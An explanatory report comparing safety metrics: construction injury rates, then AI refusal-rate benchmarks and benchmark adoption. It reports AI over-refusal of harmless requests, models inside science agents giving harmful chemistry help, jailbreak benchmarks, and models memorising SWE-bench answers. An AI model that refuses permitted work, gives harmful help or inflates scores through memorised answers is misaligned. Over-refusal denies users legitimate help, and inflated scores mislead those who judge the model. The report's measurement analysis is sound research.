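Because deaths were scarce, Bayona and colleagues studied hazards instead. Trained assessors visited construction tasks and recorded hazards with enough energy to kill, such as suspended loads or drops of more than four feet. The researchers then calculated the share of these hazards that had a safeguard, such as a fall-arrest system or a solid barrier, that would still protect workers if somebody made an unrelated mistake. Among companies of the same type, each additional recordable injury per 200,000 hours worked over the previous 18 months was associated with a safeguarded share about four percentage points lower.

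TRIR was therefore a rough guide to how well these companies controlled deadly hazards, although it couldn't predict individual deaths. A severity-weighted rate did no better. It gives a first-aid case a weight of 100, an injury needing medical treatment 500, one leading to restricted work 750 and one with time off work 1,500. Its estimated relationship with deaths was almost the same size as TRIR's and slightly less certain.

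Unlike the natural experiments with waiting times and restaurant grades, this study compared a simple metric with a sophisticated one. The extra weights added no visible accuracy. But the study included only about two dozen companies, all volunteers, and a correlation can't show that lowering TRIR would lead a company to install more safeguards.

### Injuries missing from the log

Confidence intervals only account for chance, so they are misleading if people leave injuries out of the log. Cooper reports that comparisons between Britain's Labour Force Survey and official injury reports suggest workers don't report about 57–80% of incidents. Other research that Cooper cites suggests employers report only about half of the recordable incidents they should report to the regulator. Britain's regulator receives about 63,000 reports of worker injuries a year, according to HSE's *RIDDOR background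 quality report*. If that estimate applies to these reports, employers leave out about another 63,000 injuries a year.

Employers also put injuries in the wrong category. In a 2015 British study that Cooper describes, 10% of injuries reported as major were less serious, and 25% of those reported as less serious were major. In the United States, the line between first aid and medical treatment matters most for TRIR, because first-aid cases don't count. Bayona's 31 companies had 2,793 recordable cases, of which 1,092 needed medical treatment but no time off or change of duties. If the companies had classified all 1,092 as first aid, the same injuries would have produced a combined TRIR of 0.94 instead of 1.55.

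That example is extreme, but companies do put a lot of work into classifying incidents. The trade magazine Occupational Health & Safety (2026) complains that attention shifts from how an incident happened to how to classify it.

Bonuses give people a reason to choose the more convenient category for an injury or not to report it. About a third of the 72 companies surveyed for the Construction Safety Research Alliance's *Annual Safety in Practice Report* (2025) tie leaders' incentives to safety metrics. Cooper cites research on executive bonuses in construction and warns that tying rewards to injury rates can lead to misclassification and pressure not to report. Cooper doesn't estimate how many injuries are left out of the log for this reason, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

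If the share of injuries that goes unrecorded stays constant, the recorded rate still shows an improvement. But if staff used to record half of all injuries and a new bonus leads them to record only a quarter, the recorded rate halves even though the work is just as dangerous. This error affects large companies too, because more hours worked narrow the confidence interval around the recorded rate without correcting the rate itself.

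Companies that report injuries honestly can also look less safe than they are. Bayona and colleagues found that companies with better safety briefings before each job recorded serious injuries more often in the following months. They suggest that these companies may report such injuries more consistently, although the result could have other causes.

A company can partly check for these problems. If first-aid cases rise as recordable cases fall, staff may have moved injuries from one category to the other. If injuries that are hard to hide, such as amputations, fall along with minor ones, the improvement is more likely to be real. But this check takes a lot of data. Bayona's 31 companies together had only 106 serious or fatal injuries in 22 months.

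### Hours needed to detect a change

Suppose a company wants to know whether its true TRIR has fallen from 2 to 1. Power is the chance that a test will detect a change that really happened, and researchers commonly aim for 80%. A convenient approximation uses the square root of the injury count:

1. The square root of a Poisson count has a standard deviation of about 0.5, whether the company expects 20 injuries or 200.
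2. The difference between two such square roots, one for the period before the change and one for the period after, has a standard deviation of about 0.71.
3. For 80% power with the usual 5% cutoff, the expected difference has to be 2.8 standard deviations, or about 1.98.
4. If each period contains h blocks of 200,000 hours, the company expects 2h injuries before and h after. So √(2h) − √h, which equals 0.414√h, has to be 1.98.
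5. This gives h ≈ 23, or about 4.6 million hours in each period.

The company would expect about 46 injuries before the change and 23 after it. With 2,300 full-time workers, it could compare one year with the next. The same method gives the hours needed for other changes:

| Fall in true TRIR | Hours needed in each period | Full-time workers, if each period is a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 1 | 4.6 million | 2,300 |
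| 1 to 0.5 | 9.1 million | 4,600 |
| 2 to 1.5 | 22 million | 11,000 |
| 2 to 1.8 | 149 million | 74,000 |

These figures assume that injuries follow the Poisson distribution. If clustering doubles the variance of the counts, the hours needed also double.

Hallowell's own figures agree with this calculation. With 5 million hours in each period, the interval is 1.52 to 2.64 for a rate of 2.0 and 0.68 to 1.48 for a rate of 1.0. The intervals don't overlap, so the advice against using TRIR to track a company's own performance is too broad for large companies. The alliance's 2025 report itself includes a statistical analysis of how safety programs affect injury rates, using data from its member companies.

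The direction of change in an injury rate is clear when the rate covers enough hours of work. *Your safety stats look great. That's the problem* (Baxter, 2026) is critical of injury rates but cites a fall in the US national rate from 10.9 in 1972 to 2.8 in 2018. Luck can't explain a fall that large across a whole country, although changes in recording and in the kinds of work people do may account for part of it.

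Small companies have much more difficulty detecting a change in their incident rate. A company with 200 full-time workers would need more than 11 years of data before the change and another 11 after it to detect a halving of the rate from 2 to 1. Company B, with 980,000 hours worked a year, would detect such a halving from one year to the next only about a quarter of the time.

A manager can still learn a little from weaker evidence. Company B's injury count would fall about 87% of the time if its true rate fell from 2 to 1, and about 45% of the time if its true rate stayed at 2. A lower count is therefore about twice as likely after a real halving as after no change, which is a reason to continue a cheap safety program but not to pay bonuses.

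### Why ranking contractors is harder

The same arithmetic applies when a client compares two contractors. To distinguish a true rate of 1.4 from one of 0.8 with 80% power, the client needs about 9.4 million hours from each contractor. Company B would take nearly ten years to work that many hours, and by then it might have different managers and crews. The client also has to assume that both contractors record injuries in the same way and do equally dangerous work.

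A large company that tracks its own incident rate can combine data from all its sites, keep its recording rules fixed, and wait for a large change. A client, however, often has to choose between contractors whose true rates are close together. Clients still use TRIR to screen contractors, partly because they lack a common alternative. Hallowell concedes in Construction Management's *Have we been measuring safety all wrong* that no other safety metric is as standardized.

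Even a large company can't assume that a real drop in its incident rate came from its safety program. Hallowell and colleagues point out that companies often change their programs, managers and business models in the years it takes to collect enough data. A builder that switches from roofing to interior work will probably have fewer serious falls, whether or not its safety program works. The builder could test the program by introducing it at some sites before others and comparing them over the same months, but each group of sites would need as many hours as the table gives for a single period.

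## Measurement studies of AI refusal rates

A model can get a perfect refusal rate by declining everything, much as a company can get a perfect injury rate by recording no injuries. But researchers can give every model the same prompts as often as they like, so luck and differences in the work explain much less of the gap between two models' scores than between two companies' injury rates.

Measurement studies can show whether a refusal rate ranks models sensibly and whether all the prompts used to calculate it measure the same thing, but not whether developers act on the score or whether the refusals prevent harm.

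### Tests with harmless prompts

Some benchmarks test for over-refusal, in which a model rejects a safe request. XSTest, which Paul Röttger and colleagues published in 2024, includes 250 safe prompts that sound dangerous. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first test dedicated to over-refusal. OR-Bench, by Justin Cui and colleagues, extended the idea to 80,000 prompts.

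Some of the mistaken refusals are absurd. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) quotes Llama 2, an early model from Meta, which was asked about killing a Python process and replied that it would not help to harm "any living being, including a Python process". Llama 2's successor, Llama 3, declined to help with a website for debates about free speech.

Cui and colleagues tested 32 models and found that models blocking more toxic prompts also rejected more harmless ones. Al Hasan and Biswas found almost no such trade-off in 21 models that anyone can download. The correlation between over-refusal and harmful answers was −0.03, and they concluded that a model's refusal rate provides essentially no information about how easily people can misuse it.

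That conclusion is too strong, because it depends on a single model. Airavata refused 41% of the harmless prompts in OR-Bench and still gave harmful answers to 12% of the toxic ones. Without Airavata, the correlation in their OR-Bench results is about −0.4, so models that refused more of the harmless prompts tended to give fewer harmful answers. But the trade-off is not strict, since Qwen-2.5-7B refused 0.8% of the harmless prompts and gave harmful answers to only 0.16% of the toxic ones.

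The same study also provides a good argument for counting refusals. Graders can agree much more easily on what a refusal is than on what counts as harmful help. Two language models graded every answer, and the over-refusal rates they assigned to the tested models correlated at 0.990. The harmful-answer rates correlated at only 0.356, and one tested model's rate was 0.11% according to one grader and 1.12% according to the other.

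One of the researchers checked 50 cases in which the graders disagreed, and reports agreeing with one grader in 47 and with the other in 41. Those figures can't both be right, because they add up to 88, so the check doesn't show which grader to trust.

### From counting refusals to judging answers

OpenAI trained its earlier models to decide whether a request was acceptable and to refuse if it wasn't. With GPT-5 in 2025, it introduced "safe completions", a training approach based on whether the answer is safe rather than on a yes-or-no judgement of the user's intent. This training penalizes answers that break the company's rules, with larger penalties for worse violations, and otherwise rewards helpfulness. A refusal can still earn a reward if it suggests a safe alternative.

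The change from refusals to safe completions matters most for dual-use questions, which have both legitimate and harmful uses. A model that can only accept or refuse must give full help or none, while one that gives safe completions can explain the general principle and leave out the dangerous details. From tests of its own models, OpenAI reported that GPT-5 was safer than the refusal-trained o3, especially on dual-use prompts, and much more helpful.

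A falling refusal rate may mean that a model has become more dangerous, or that its developer has replaced refusals with limited answers that are just as safe. Developers now often score the safety of responses instead in system cards, the reports they publish about new models. OpenAI reports the share of responses that do not violate its policies in its GPT-5.2 card, and Anthropic reports "harmless response rates" for Opus 5. Both measures count a refusal as safe, so they should still be reported with an over-refusal rate.

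Anthropic's tests of cyberattack-related requests in its coding tool found that Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones. A reader who saw only one of these results would misjudge the change.

Fable 5 makes it harder to say what counts as a refusal. When its safeguards flag a query on certain topics, the user gets an answer from an older model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic says this happens in less than 5% of sessions on average, and that the safeguards sometimes flag harmless requests. According to the newsletter article *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis included the older model's answers in Fable 5's score. Another firm, Vals AI, published two sets of scores, one that included those answers and one that counted every refusal as a failure.

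Anthropic's safeguards for Fable 5.1 wrongly block fewer requests than Fable 5's did at launch. Anthropic says they are still more likely to trigger than Opus 5's because it chose a wider safety margin for a model with stronger cyber skills.

### Matched prompts and Youden's J

Weidener and colleagues tested 19 models in May 2026 with 141 prompts about protein design. The prompts form 47 sets of three. Within a set, only the target protein changes and the task stays the same, so a difference in refusals should come from the risk of the target. The first version uses a harmless human protein, the "borderline" version uses one from a dangerous germ such as the tuberculosis bacterium, and the "dual-use" version uses a toxin or a protein from one of the most tightly controlled pathogens. Each model received each prompt five times, and a panel of AI judges classified the answers.

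They summarize the results with Youden's J:

J = share of risky prompts refused − share of harmless prompts refused

A model that refuses everything gets 1 − 1 = 0, and a model that answers everything gets 0 − 0 = 0. Only a model that refuses every risky prompt and no harmless one reaches 1. A negative J means that the model refuses harmless prompts more often than risky ones. In the main results, the dual-use prompts count as the risky ones. These are seven of the 19 models:

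| Model | Harmless refused | Dual-use refused | All prompts refused | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 (Moonshot AI) | 91.5% | 95.3% | 94.6% | 0.038 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | 76.6% | 100% | 90.9% | 0.234 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 33.3% | 100% | 75.0% | 0.667 |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 57.9% | 87.7% | 65.8% | 0.298 |
| Grok 4.20 (xAI) | 3.0% | 81.7% | 46.3% | 0.787 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 3.8% | 17.0% | 7.8% | 0.132 |
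| Llama 3.3 70B (Meta) | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.004 |

Kimi K2.6 refused the most prompts but barely distinguished harmless prompts from risky ones. Grok 4.20 had the highest J of all 19 models, although it ranked seventh by overall refusal rate.

The refusal rate was also misleading as a measure of change over time. It rose from 75.0% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 90.9% for Opus 4.7 because over-refusal increased. This wasn't a gain in safety, since Opus 4.6 already refused every dual-use prompt. Opus 4.7 mostly refused 23 prompts that Opus 4.6 had mostly answered, 21 of them about harmless human proteins, and no prompts changed in the other direction. Chance can't plausibly explain such a one-sided change on identical prompts. J fell from 0.667 to 0.234 as the refusal rate rose.

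### What J leaves open

The dual-use prompts have a legitimate research purpose, so refusing them isn't clearly right. A researcher who wants a protein that binds to a toxin may be working on a treatment. Weidener and colleagues therefore also tested 15 requests with an openly harmful aim and no such purpose. If these are used as the risky prompts, Grok 4.20 still ranks first with a J of 0.970, but Gemini 3.1 Pro rises from eighth to second with 0.922. Gemini refused nearly all the openly harmful requests and few of the dual-use ones. This could be good judgement or a weakness, depending on how a model should handle dual-use research.

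Gemini also gave partial answers, with caveats or missing steps, to 64% of the dual-use prompts. Counting only refusals groups these with full answers. Weidener and colleagues did not examine how much dangerous help the partial answers contained.

The paper's definition of "strict refusal" is also inconsistent. Both the methods and the results include direct refusals, but the methods add answers without content, while the results add answers that deflect the question. According to a supplement, the main test counted all three. The paper also gives two ranges of refusal rates for the 19 models, 0.1% to 94.6% and 0.6% to 94.9%. The differences are small at the extremes, but GPT-5.4 Mini refused 42% of dual-use prompts under the results definition and 31% under the methods definition.

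All five authors work for Applied Scientific Intelligence, a company in this field that has an interest in models refusing less research. That interest is less of a worry for the counts, which outsiders can check by rerunning the 141 prompts, than for the decision to judge models by J.

That decision matters because J gives a percentage point of over-refusal the same weight as a percentage point of missed risky prompts, however common or serious each error is. Suppose users send a million prompts, a model should refuse 1,000 of them, and the rates in the table apply. Claude Opus 4.6 would refuse about 333,000 harmless prompts and answer none of the risky ones. Grok 4.20 would refuse about 30,000 harmless prompts and answer 183 risky ones. Opus 4.6 is the better choice, despite its lower J, if answering one risky prompt is worse than refusing about 1,650 harmless ones.

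J is still a simple metric, because an outsider can compute it by subtracting one rate from another. It corrects the worst fault of the refusal rate without any weights or statistical model. Publishing the two rates separately is even simpler and lets readers decide how to weigh the errors.

### The same models on another test

*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) tested 52 models on biology questions, ten times each. It used 398 prompts that a model should refuse for general users and 144 that it should answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 96.4% of the risky prompts but answered only 76.3% of the harmless ones, mostly failing on those closest to dangerous topics. DeepSeek-V3.1 refused 5.6% of the risky prompts. Most models answered more than 98% of the harmless prompts.

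On these prompts, J is slightly above 0.8 for Claude Opus 4.8 and slightly below 0.8 for Grok 4.20, so Grok's lead in the protein test doesn't carry over. The results conflict much more for Kimi K2.6, which refused under 30% of the risky prompts here but 91.5% of the harmless protein-design prompts. Both teams counted answers that dodge the question as refusals, so their definitions don't explain the gap. Differences in the tasks, the instructions or how the teams accessed the model may explain it, but neither team tested this.

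Refusal rates can also change within weeks under the same model name. Marshall and colleagues repeated their test on four models in July 2026:

| Model | Risky prompts refused, first run | Risky prompts refused, July |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9% | 95.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.2% | 68.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.2% | 52.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5% | 73.5% |

Part of the explanation is that developers put filters around their models and can change them at any time. In the first run, none of Gemini's refusals came from such a filter, but by July almost all of them did. A refusal rate therefore describes a service on one date, and a buyer who relies on a published figure from the spring may see a quite different rate in the summer.

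One model's refusal rate does not show how much dangerous information is out of reach, because a person it refuses can put the same question to a more permissive model. Only ten of the 398 risky prompts were reliably refused by all 52 models.

### One score for several traits

Stanford University's HELM Safety averages results from five benchmarks into one score. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, October 2026) examined whether this score contains a sound measure of the tendency to refuse harmful requests. Four of the five benchmarks could plausibly measure this tendency, but three of them were saturated, with average pass rates between 0.92 and 0.94 across 81 models. Only HarmBench, with an average pass rate of 0.67, had enough variation to study.

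If refusal is a single trait, HarmBench should work like an exam in one subject. Each model has one level of ability, each prompt has a difficulty, and these are enough to predict who passes what. Stewart and colleagues tested this in three steps:

1. They set aside a fifth of the results of the 81 models on 398 prompts.
2. They fitted statistical models to the rest. Some gave each AI model a single ability. Another gave it three, for direct requests, requests inside a longer text, and requests to reproduce copyrighted material.
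3. They used each statistical model to predict the results they had set aside.

They scored the predictions by log-loss, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the statistical model gave to what actually happened. Lower scores are better. The last column shows each score converted back to a typical probability. The first row is a comparison that the audit doesn't include.

| Prediction | Log-loss | Typical probability for the actual result |
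|---|---|---|
| The average pass rate of 67%, every time | 0.63 | 53% |
| One trait, standard version | 0.470 | 63% |
| One trait, best version | 0.322 | 72% |
| Three traits | 0.258 | 77% |

The fair comparison is between 0.322 and 0.258. A one-trait version with fewer parameters than the standard one reached 0.330, so the standard version probably did poorly because it was hard to fit. The three-trait version still did better than the best one-trait version in all five random splits of the data.

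The copyright prompts are the main reason two models with the same overall score can differ in how they handle dangerous requests. Whether a model recites a protected text depends largely on whether it memorized the text in training, which has little to do with recognizing danger. Suppose model X passes none of the 100 copyright prompts and 268 of the 298 others, while model Y passes all 100 copyright prompts and 168 of the others. Both score 67%, but X fails on 30 potentially dangerous requests and Y fails on 130.

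Without the copyright prompts, a model with two traits had a log-loss of 0.278, a consistent but small difference from the 0.293 of a model with one trait. A single refusal score therefore loses little information about the remaining prompts. Although the audit required a sophisticated method, a developer could correct most of the problem by reporting two simple refusal rates, one for copyright prompts and one for all others.

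The audit has limitations. Its 81 models are those that happened to be on the leaderboard, many come from the same few developers, and two language models graded the answers. Google, which sells some of the models, supported the work.

### Fewer refusals without more harm

A model may also stop refusing without becoming more useful to someone with bad intentions. In Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026), in *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, four GPT models faced 50 harmful chemistry requests, first alone and then inside five science agents. An agent is software that lets a language model use tools and work through several steps. A keyword search counted refusals, and AI judges decided whether an answer gave harmful help. For plain requests, without any attempt at a jailbreak, one of the five agents produced two very different results:

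| System | Refusal rate | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna alone | 46.0% | 2.7% |
| GPT-6-Luna in DrugAgent | 8.7% | 1.3% |
| GPT-5.2 alone | 98.7% | 1.3% |
| GPT-5.2 in DrugAgent | 18.7% | 50.0% |

With GPT-6-Luna, most refusals disappeared, but harmful help stayed rare, and the difference between 2.7% and 1.3% is only two answers out of 150. With GPT-5.2, refusals also fell sharply, but half of the attempts to get harmful help succeeded. Only the GPT-5.2 change was alarming, but the refusal rate alone would have made both look that way.

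The totals don't show what GPT-6-Luna wrote when it neither refused nor helped. Lee and colleagues say these answers may have been incomplete or technically unsuccessful, and warn that errors are unlikely to protect anyone for long as models improve. General incompetence is not a sufficient explanation, because GPT-5.2 still gave harmful help half the time inside DrugAgent, even though its score on a set of hard science questions fell there from 62% to 28%.

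### When a refusal rate shows the right direction

Refusal rates did better across all 20 combinations of model and agent in that study. For plain requests, the refusal rate fell by more than ten percentage points in 13 of the 20. In six of those 13, the share of requests that succeeded at least once in three tries rose by ten points or more. It did not rise that much in any of the other seven combinations. A sharp drop in refusals was therefore a useful warning, although about half of the drops were false alarms.

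A developer could use the refusal rate as a warning by counting refusals after every change, which takes little effort, and carefully reviewing the answers when the count drops. This warning is weaker against skilled attackers. Under the most persistent attack in the study, harmful success with GPT-5.2 rose from 56% to 76% inside an agent called ChemToolAgent, while refusals, which were already rare and had little room to fall, dropped only from 10% to 6%.

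A rising refusal rate needs a different check, because the extra refusals may all be of harmless prompts, as they mostly were with Claude Opus 4.7. Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusals of risky prompts rose by 28 points between the two runs of the biology test, while the share of harmless prompts it answered changed by no more than about two points. The first rate correctly indicated an improvement, but only the rate on harmless prompts could confirm it. When refusals of both risky and harmless prompts rise, as they did for Sonnet 5, someone has to decide how much over-refusal the extra protection is worth.

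The test conditions also have to stay the same. Weidener and colleagues tested five models with four general instructions. The refusal rates of the two Anthropic models varied by at most 6.7 percentage points, but those of the other three varied by 27 to 87 points, mostly because one of the instructions told the model to refuse when in doubt. A developer that rewrites its standard instructions between two tests can greatly change the refusal rate without retraining the model.

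## Adoption records of AI benchmarks

Even a well-designed refusal test changes nothing if no developer runs it. Researchers trace the use of a benchmark by counting the papers that report results on it, following its leaderboard (a public ranking of models by score), and checking which scores developers publish when they release a model. These records cover thousands of tests over many years, but researchers can't tell from them why someone chose one test over another, or whether using it made any system safer. Developers can also omit bad scores from their tables.

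### A few datasets get most of the use

Complaints about standard tests go back decades. In 1992, Jaime Carbonell, then editor of the journal *Machine Learning*, objected that researchers measured accuracy on a well-known collection of datasets "without regard to performance on a larger external task" (quoted in *Machine Learning that Matters*, 2012).

*Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (Koch, Denton and colleagues, 2021) examined how researchers choose datasets. The study covers 43,140 papers from 2015 to 2020, according to Koch's 2023 summary of the same title. Researchers working on the same kind of task increasingly used the same few datasets, and a small number of elite institutions had created many of the most popular ones. Language research was an exception, with more new datasets than average.

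Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022), in *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, used Papers With Code, a website that collected published scores. They found 3,765 benchmarks for language and computer vision, but only 51% had results from three or more dates. The top 10% of language datasets and the top 5% of computer vision datasets each appeared in as many papers as all the others in their field combined.

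They also sorted 1,079 score histories by shape. In 460 the best score rose steadily, in 378 it came close to its ceiling early and then flattened, and in 241 it stayed flat for a while and then jumped. A curve also flattens when the technology stalls or researchers lose interest, so the 378 are not all saturated tests. Akhtar and colleagues checked for saturation more directly and found a high level in about half of their benchmarks.

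Papers With Code missed many results. To estimate how many, Ott and colleagues read 365 papers that cited a sample of 20 datasets, and found new record scores in 14 of them. They concluded that the website held about a third of all record scores, though with only 14 such papers, the true share could be from about 20% to 54%. Some benchmarks that look abandoned may therefore just have incomplete records.

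### What popular datasets have in common

Ott and colleagues then compared 20 heavily used datasets with 20 that few people used:

| | Heavily used | Little used |
|---|---|---|
| Creators advertised a leaderboard | 35% | 0% |
| First or last author from a top company or university | 50% | 20% |
| Part of a competition | 10% | 15% |
| Kinds of task tested (median) | 2 | 1 |
| Separate tests included (median) | 2 | 1 |

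The leaderboard gap is seven datasets to none, which would occur by chance less than one time in 100. The prestige gap, ten to four, is weaker evidence because a gap that large would occur by chance about one time in ten.

A leaderboard lets readers compare models without studying the test, which fits the idea that simple results spread. But Ott and colleagues point out that creators who build a leaderboard may also have made the whole dataset easier to use. The popular datasets were also broader than the others. Ott and colleagues recommend leaderboards but advise against merging everything into one score, because developers would then optimize for it.

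### A catalogue of 195 safety benchmarks

*AISafetyBenchExplorer* (Solanke, 2026), the most recent record of safety tests, lists 195 benchmarks from 2018 to 2026. Researchers published 57 of them in 2023, about four times as many as the year before. The annual number fell by 18% in 2024 and more steeply in 2025.

Solanke's catalogue puts only seven of its 195 benchmarks in a "Popular" tier, for those that are clearly community standards or have many citations. The other tiers describe how complex a benchmark is, so the catalogue doesn't rank the other 188 by use. Because the "Popular" tier is based on reputation, it doesn't show how many developers run the seven benchmarks in it.

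Solanke classifies the code repositories of 137 benchmarks and the hosted datasets of 96 as stale, but the paper gives no cutoff for staleness. A fixed list of prompts can stay useful for years without an update, but the software that runs a test tends to break as other programs change, and a public list becomes easier to train on.

The catalogue also records how each benchmark computes its metrics. Three benchmarks report a "safety score". In NESSiE, it measures whether a model withholds information it should keep secret. In CASTLE, it gives equal weight to several aspects of safety for an individual student, and in MedSafetyBench it is a weighted score for medical safety. The three scores therefore can't be compared with one another. Benchmarks also compute attack success rates differently. Some count every successful attack, some count each attack strategy once, and others grade how severe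 the harmful answer is.

Solanke acknowledges that the paper has no full count of such clashes, so it shows that they exist but not how common they are. Some of its examples are also less misleading than others. For example, OR-Bench calls its metric an "over-refusal rate", which at least distinguishes it from a refusal rate.

NESSiE also has a simple way to prevent models from scoring well by refusing everything. It pairs a request for secret information with a request for information the user is allowed to have, and gives credit only if the model handles both correctly. A model that gets 80% of each kind right could pass as few as 60% of the pairs if its mistakes fall on different pairs. The score can still be computed by counting the pairs passed.

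### Whether fragmentation slows adoption

Solanke argues that the field's main problem is fragmentation, not a lack of tests. With 195 tests to choose from and few shared definitions, a developer has good reason to pick the ones its competitors already report, because scores are most useful when readers can compare them. Developers can therefore rely heavily on a few tests even when many are available. Newer and better tests that nobody reports yet are probably at the greatest disadvantage.

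Variety also has benefits. A test of medical advice can't replace a test of cyberattacks, and a flaw in one benchmark does less damage when others are available. Fragmentation is most harmful when outsiders, such as buyers or regulators, want to compare models but each developer has reported results on different benchmarks.

Agreeing on definitions would remove much of this harm without reducing the number of tests. Solanke proposes that every new benchmark come with a standard description of what each metric counts, who or what judges the answers, and how the results are combined. Adoption records can't show whether this would increase use, because no comparable group of safety benchmarks has had such descriptions.

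### AdvBench and its successors

Zou and colleagues released AdvBench, a list of harmful requests, in 2023 with a paper on automated jailbreaks. Researchers studying attacks and defences quickly adopted it. It was free and easy to run, and it gave a simple metric, the share of requests that a model answered without using a stock refusal phrase.

By early 2024 researchers had pointed out that many of the requests were near-duplicates, including several for bomb-making instructions, and that the phrase search counted useless answers as successful attacks. Three successors appeared within a few months. HarmBench covered more kinds of harm and used a language model to judge answers, StrongREJECT graded how specific and convincing an answer was, and JailbreakBench offered a smaller, more varied list. Stanford later included HarmBench in HELM Safety, where Stewart and colleagues found that its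 copyright prompts measured a different trait from the rest.

The paper that introduced AdvBench has more than 2,600 citations, according to Solanke, who worries that so much work builds on a paper that never went through peer review. But the citation count is a poor measure of the benchmark's use. Many researchers cite the paper for its attack method, and in the sample that Ott and colleagues read, only a small fraction of the papers citing a dataset reported results on it. Citation counts also never fall, so they can't show whether researchers have switched to AdvBench's successors.

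### SWE-bench Verified

In SWE-bench, released in 2023, a model must change the code of one of 12 open-source Python projects to resolve a bug report or feature request. The score is the share of tasks on which the new code passes hidden tests. OpenAI used the benchmark as a safety metric. Under the company's Preparedness Framework, its policy for tracking dangerous capabilities, the ability to do software work without help was one criterion for rating a model "Medium" risk for autonomy.

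OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains that some of the original SWE-bench tasks were impossible. One required the model to match the exact wording of a warning message that the task never mentioned. OpenAI had 93 software developers review 1,699 tasks. Three people checked each task, and OpenAI dropped it if even one of them found a serious fault, which removed 68% of the tasks. OpenAI and the creators of SWE-bench selected 500 of the rest and released them as SWE-bench Verified in August 2024.

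GPT-4o's score rose from 16% on the old set to 33% on the new one. The new tasks were easier on average, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as would be expected if the reviewers had removed impossible tasks.

The new version was easy to adopt because it gave a single percentage score, people had checked it, and its software made the tests simpler to run. Developers soon reported it as a standard metric when they released leading models. OpenAI had warned at launch that models had probably seen some of the tasks in training, because the projects were public.

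In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* recommended that everyone stop reporting the benchmark's scores. The company had audited 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious faults in 59% of them. For example, some tests required a particular function name, and others checked for features that the task didn't specify.

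That is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the full set. If the tasks outside the audit are all sound, a model that solved every sound task and none of the faulty ones would score about 84%. The best published score was already 80.9%.

OpenAI also found signs that models had memorized answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. By comparison, the best published score had risen by only 30 tasks in the previous six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%. On one of the 31 tasks, GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned a setting that wasn't named in the task but that the project had added in a later release.

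As a further check, OpenAI had GPT-5 question one model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. All three reproduced the original fix or the exact wording of the problem for some tasks. GPT-5 had the answers and could have revealed them, so OpenAI had a second model check the clearest cases for leaks.

OpenAI now recommends SWE-bench Pro, where it found some contamination, but less than in SWE-bench Verified. The research organization Epoch AI still runs 484 of the SWE-bench Verified tasks but labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page. OpenAI competes on these scores, so it has an interest in which test becomes standard, but it also helped create the test it was criticizing.

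SWE-bench Verified was OpenAI's preferred coding test for 18 months. For most of that time, higher scores probably reflected real improvement, because the best score rose by more than 200 tasks, many more than the audit found to be faulty. The test stopped being useful once the remaining gains were no larger than its known errors.

### METR's time horizon

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, introduced a different kind of metric in March 2025. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) proposed the "time horizon" as "an intuitive measure of real-world capability compared to humans". METR times skilled people on a range of software tasks, has a model attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve to the results. In a simplified form, the chance that the model completes a task that takes a person time t is

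p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where h is the 50% time horizon, the length at which the model should succeed half the time. The other parameter, β, describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is h/4^(1/β). If h is four hours and β is 1, the 80% horizon is one hour. If β is 0.6, it is only 24 minutes, although the 50% horizon is the same.

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reported that the time horizon of AI models had doubled about every seven months for six years. Forecasters used the trend in their predictions of when AI could automate programming, and journalists wrote about the chart. The horizon is measured in hours, which are easy to understand even for people who know nothing about the tasks.

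Like the pluses and minuses in Wisconsin's hospital report, the time horizon is a simple display of a sophisticated measure. METR publishes its data and code, so outsiders can refit the curve. It keeps about 85% of the tasks private, which makes memorized answers less likely than on SWE-bench Verified but prevents outsiders from rerunning the full test.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the time horizon measures how hard a task is for people, and that models usually finish much faster. Many readers took it to be the length of time an AI can work alone. In January 2026, one of the metric's main developers listed its limitations (METR, 2026). Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. A more flexible curve would have fitted better, but METR had kept the simple one partly so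 that people could understand it.

In March, METR (2026) estimated that fitting other reasonable curves would lower recent models' 50% time horizons by up to 35% and raise their 80% time horizons by up to 100%. Its task set had about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours. By May, 14 months after introducing the metric, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

Critics found other weaknesses. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks covered the range from one to four hours, where the leading models of 2025 fell. The tasks' topics were public, so a developer could train a model for them, even by accident. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks barely get harder for AI between two and 30 minutes. Extending a model's time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore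 much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

The trend in time horizons is more reliable than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, November 2026) allowed for errors in how long people take to complete the tasks. A large systematic error could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but no version of the analysis changed the doubling time by as much as 10%. If every horizon is really half as long, a rise from two hours to four becomes a rise from one to two, which is still one doubling. Time horizon is therefore a good example of a directional metric, at least for software tasks like METR's.

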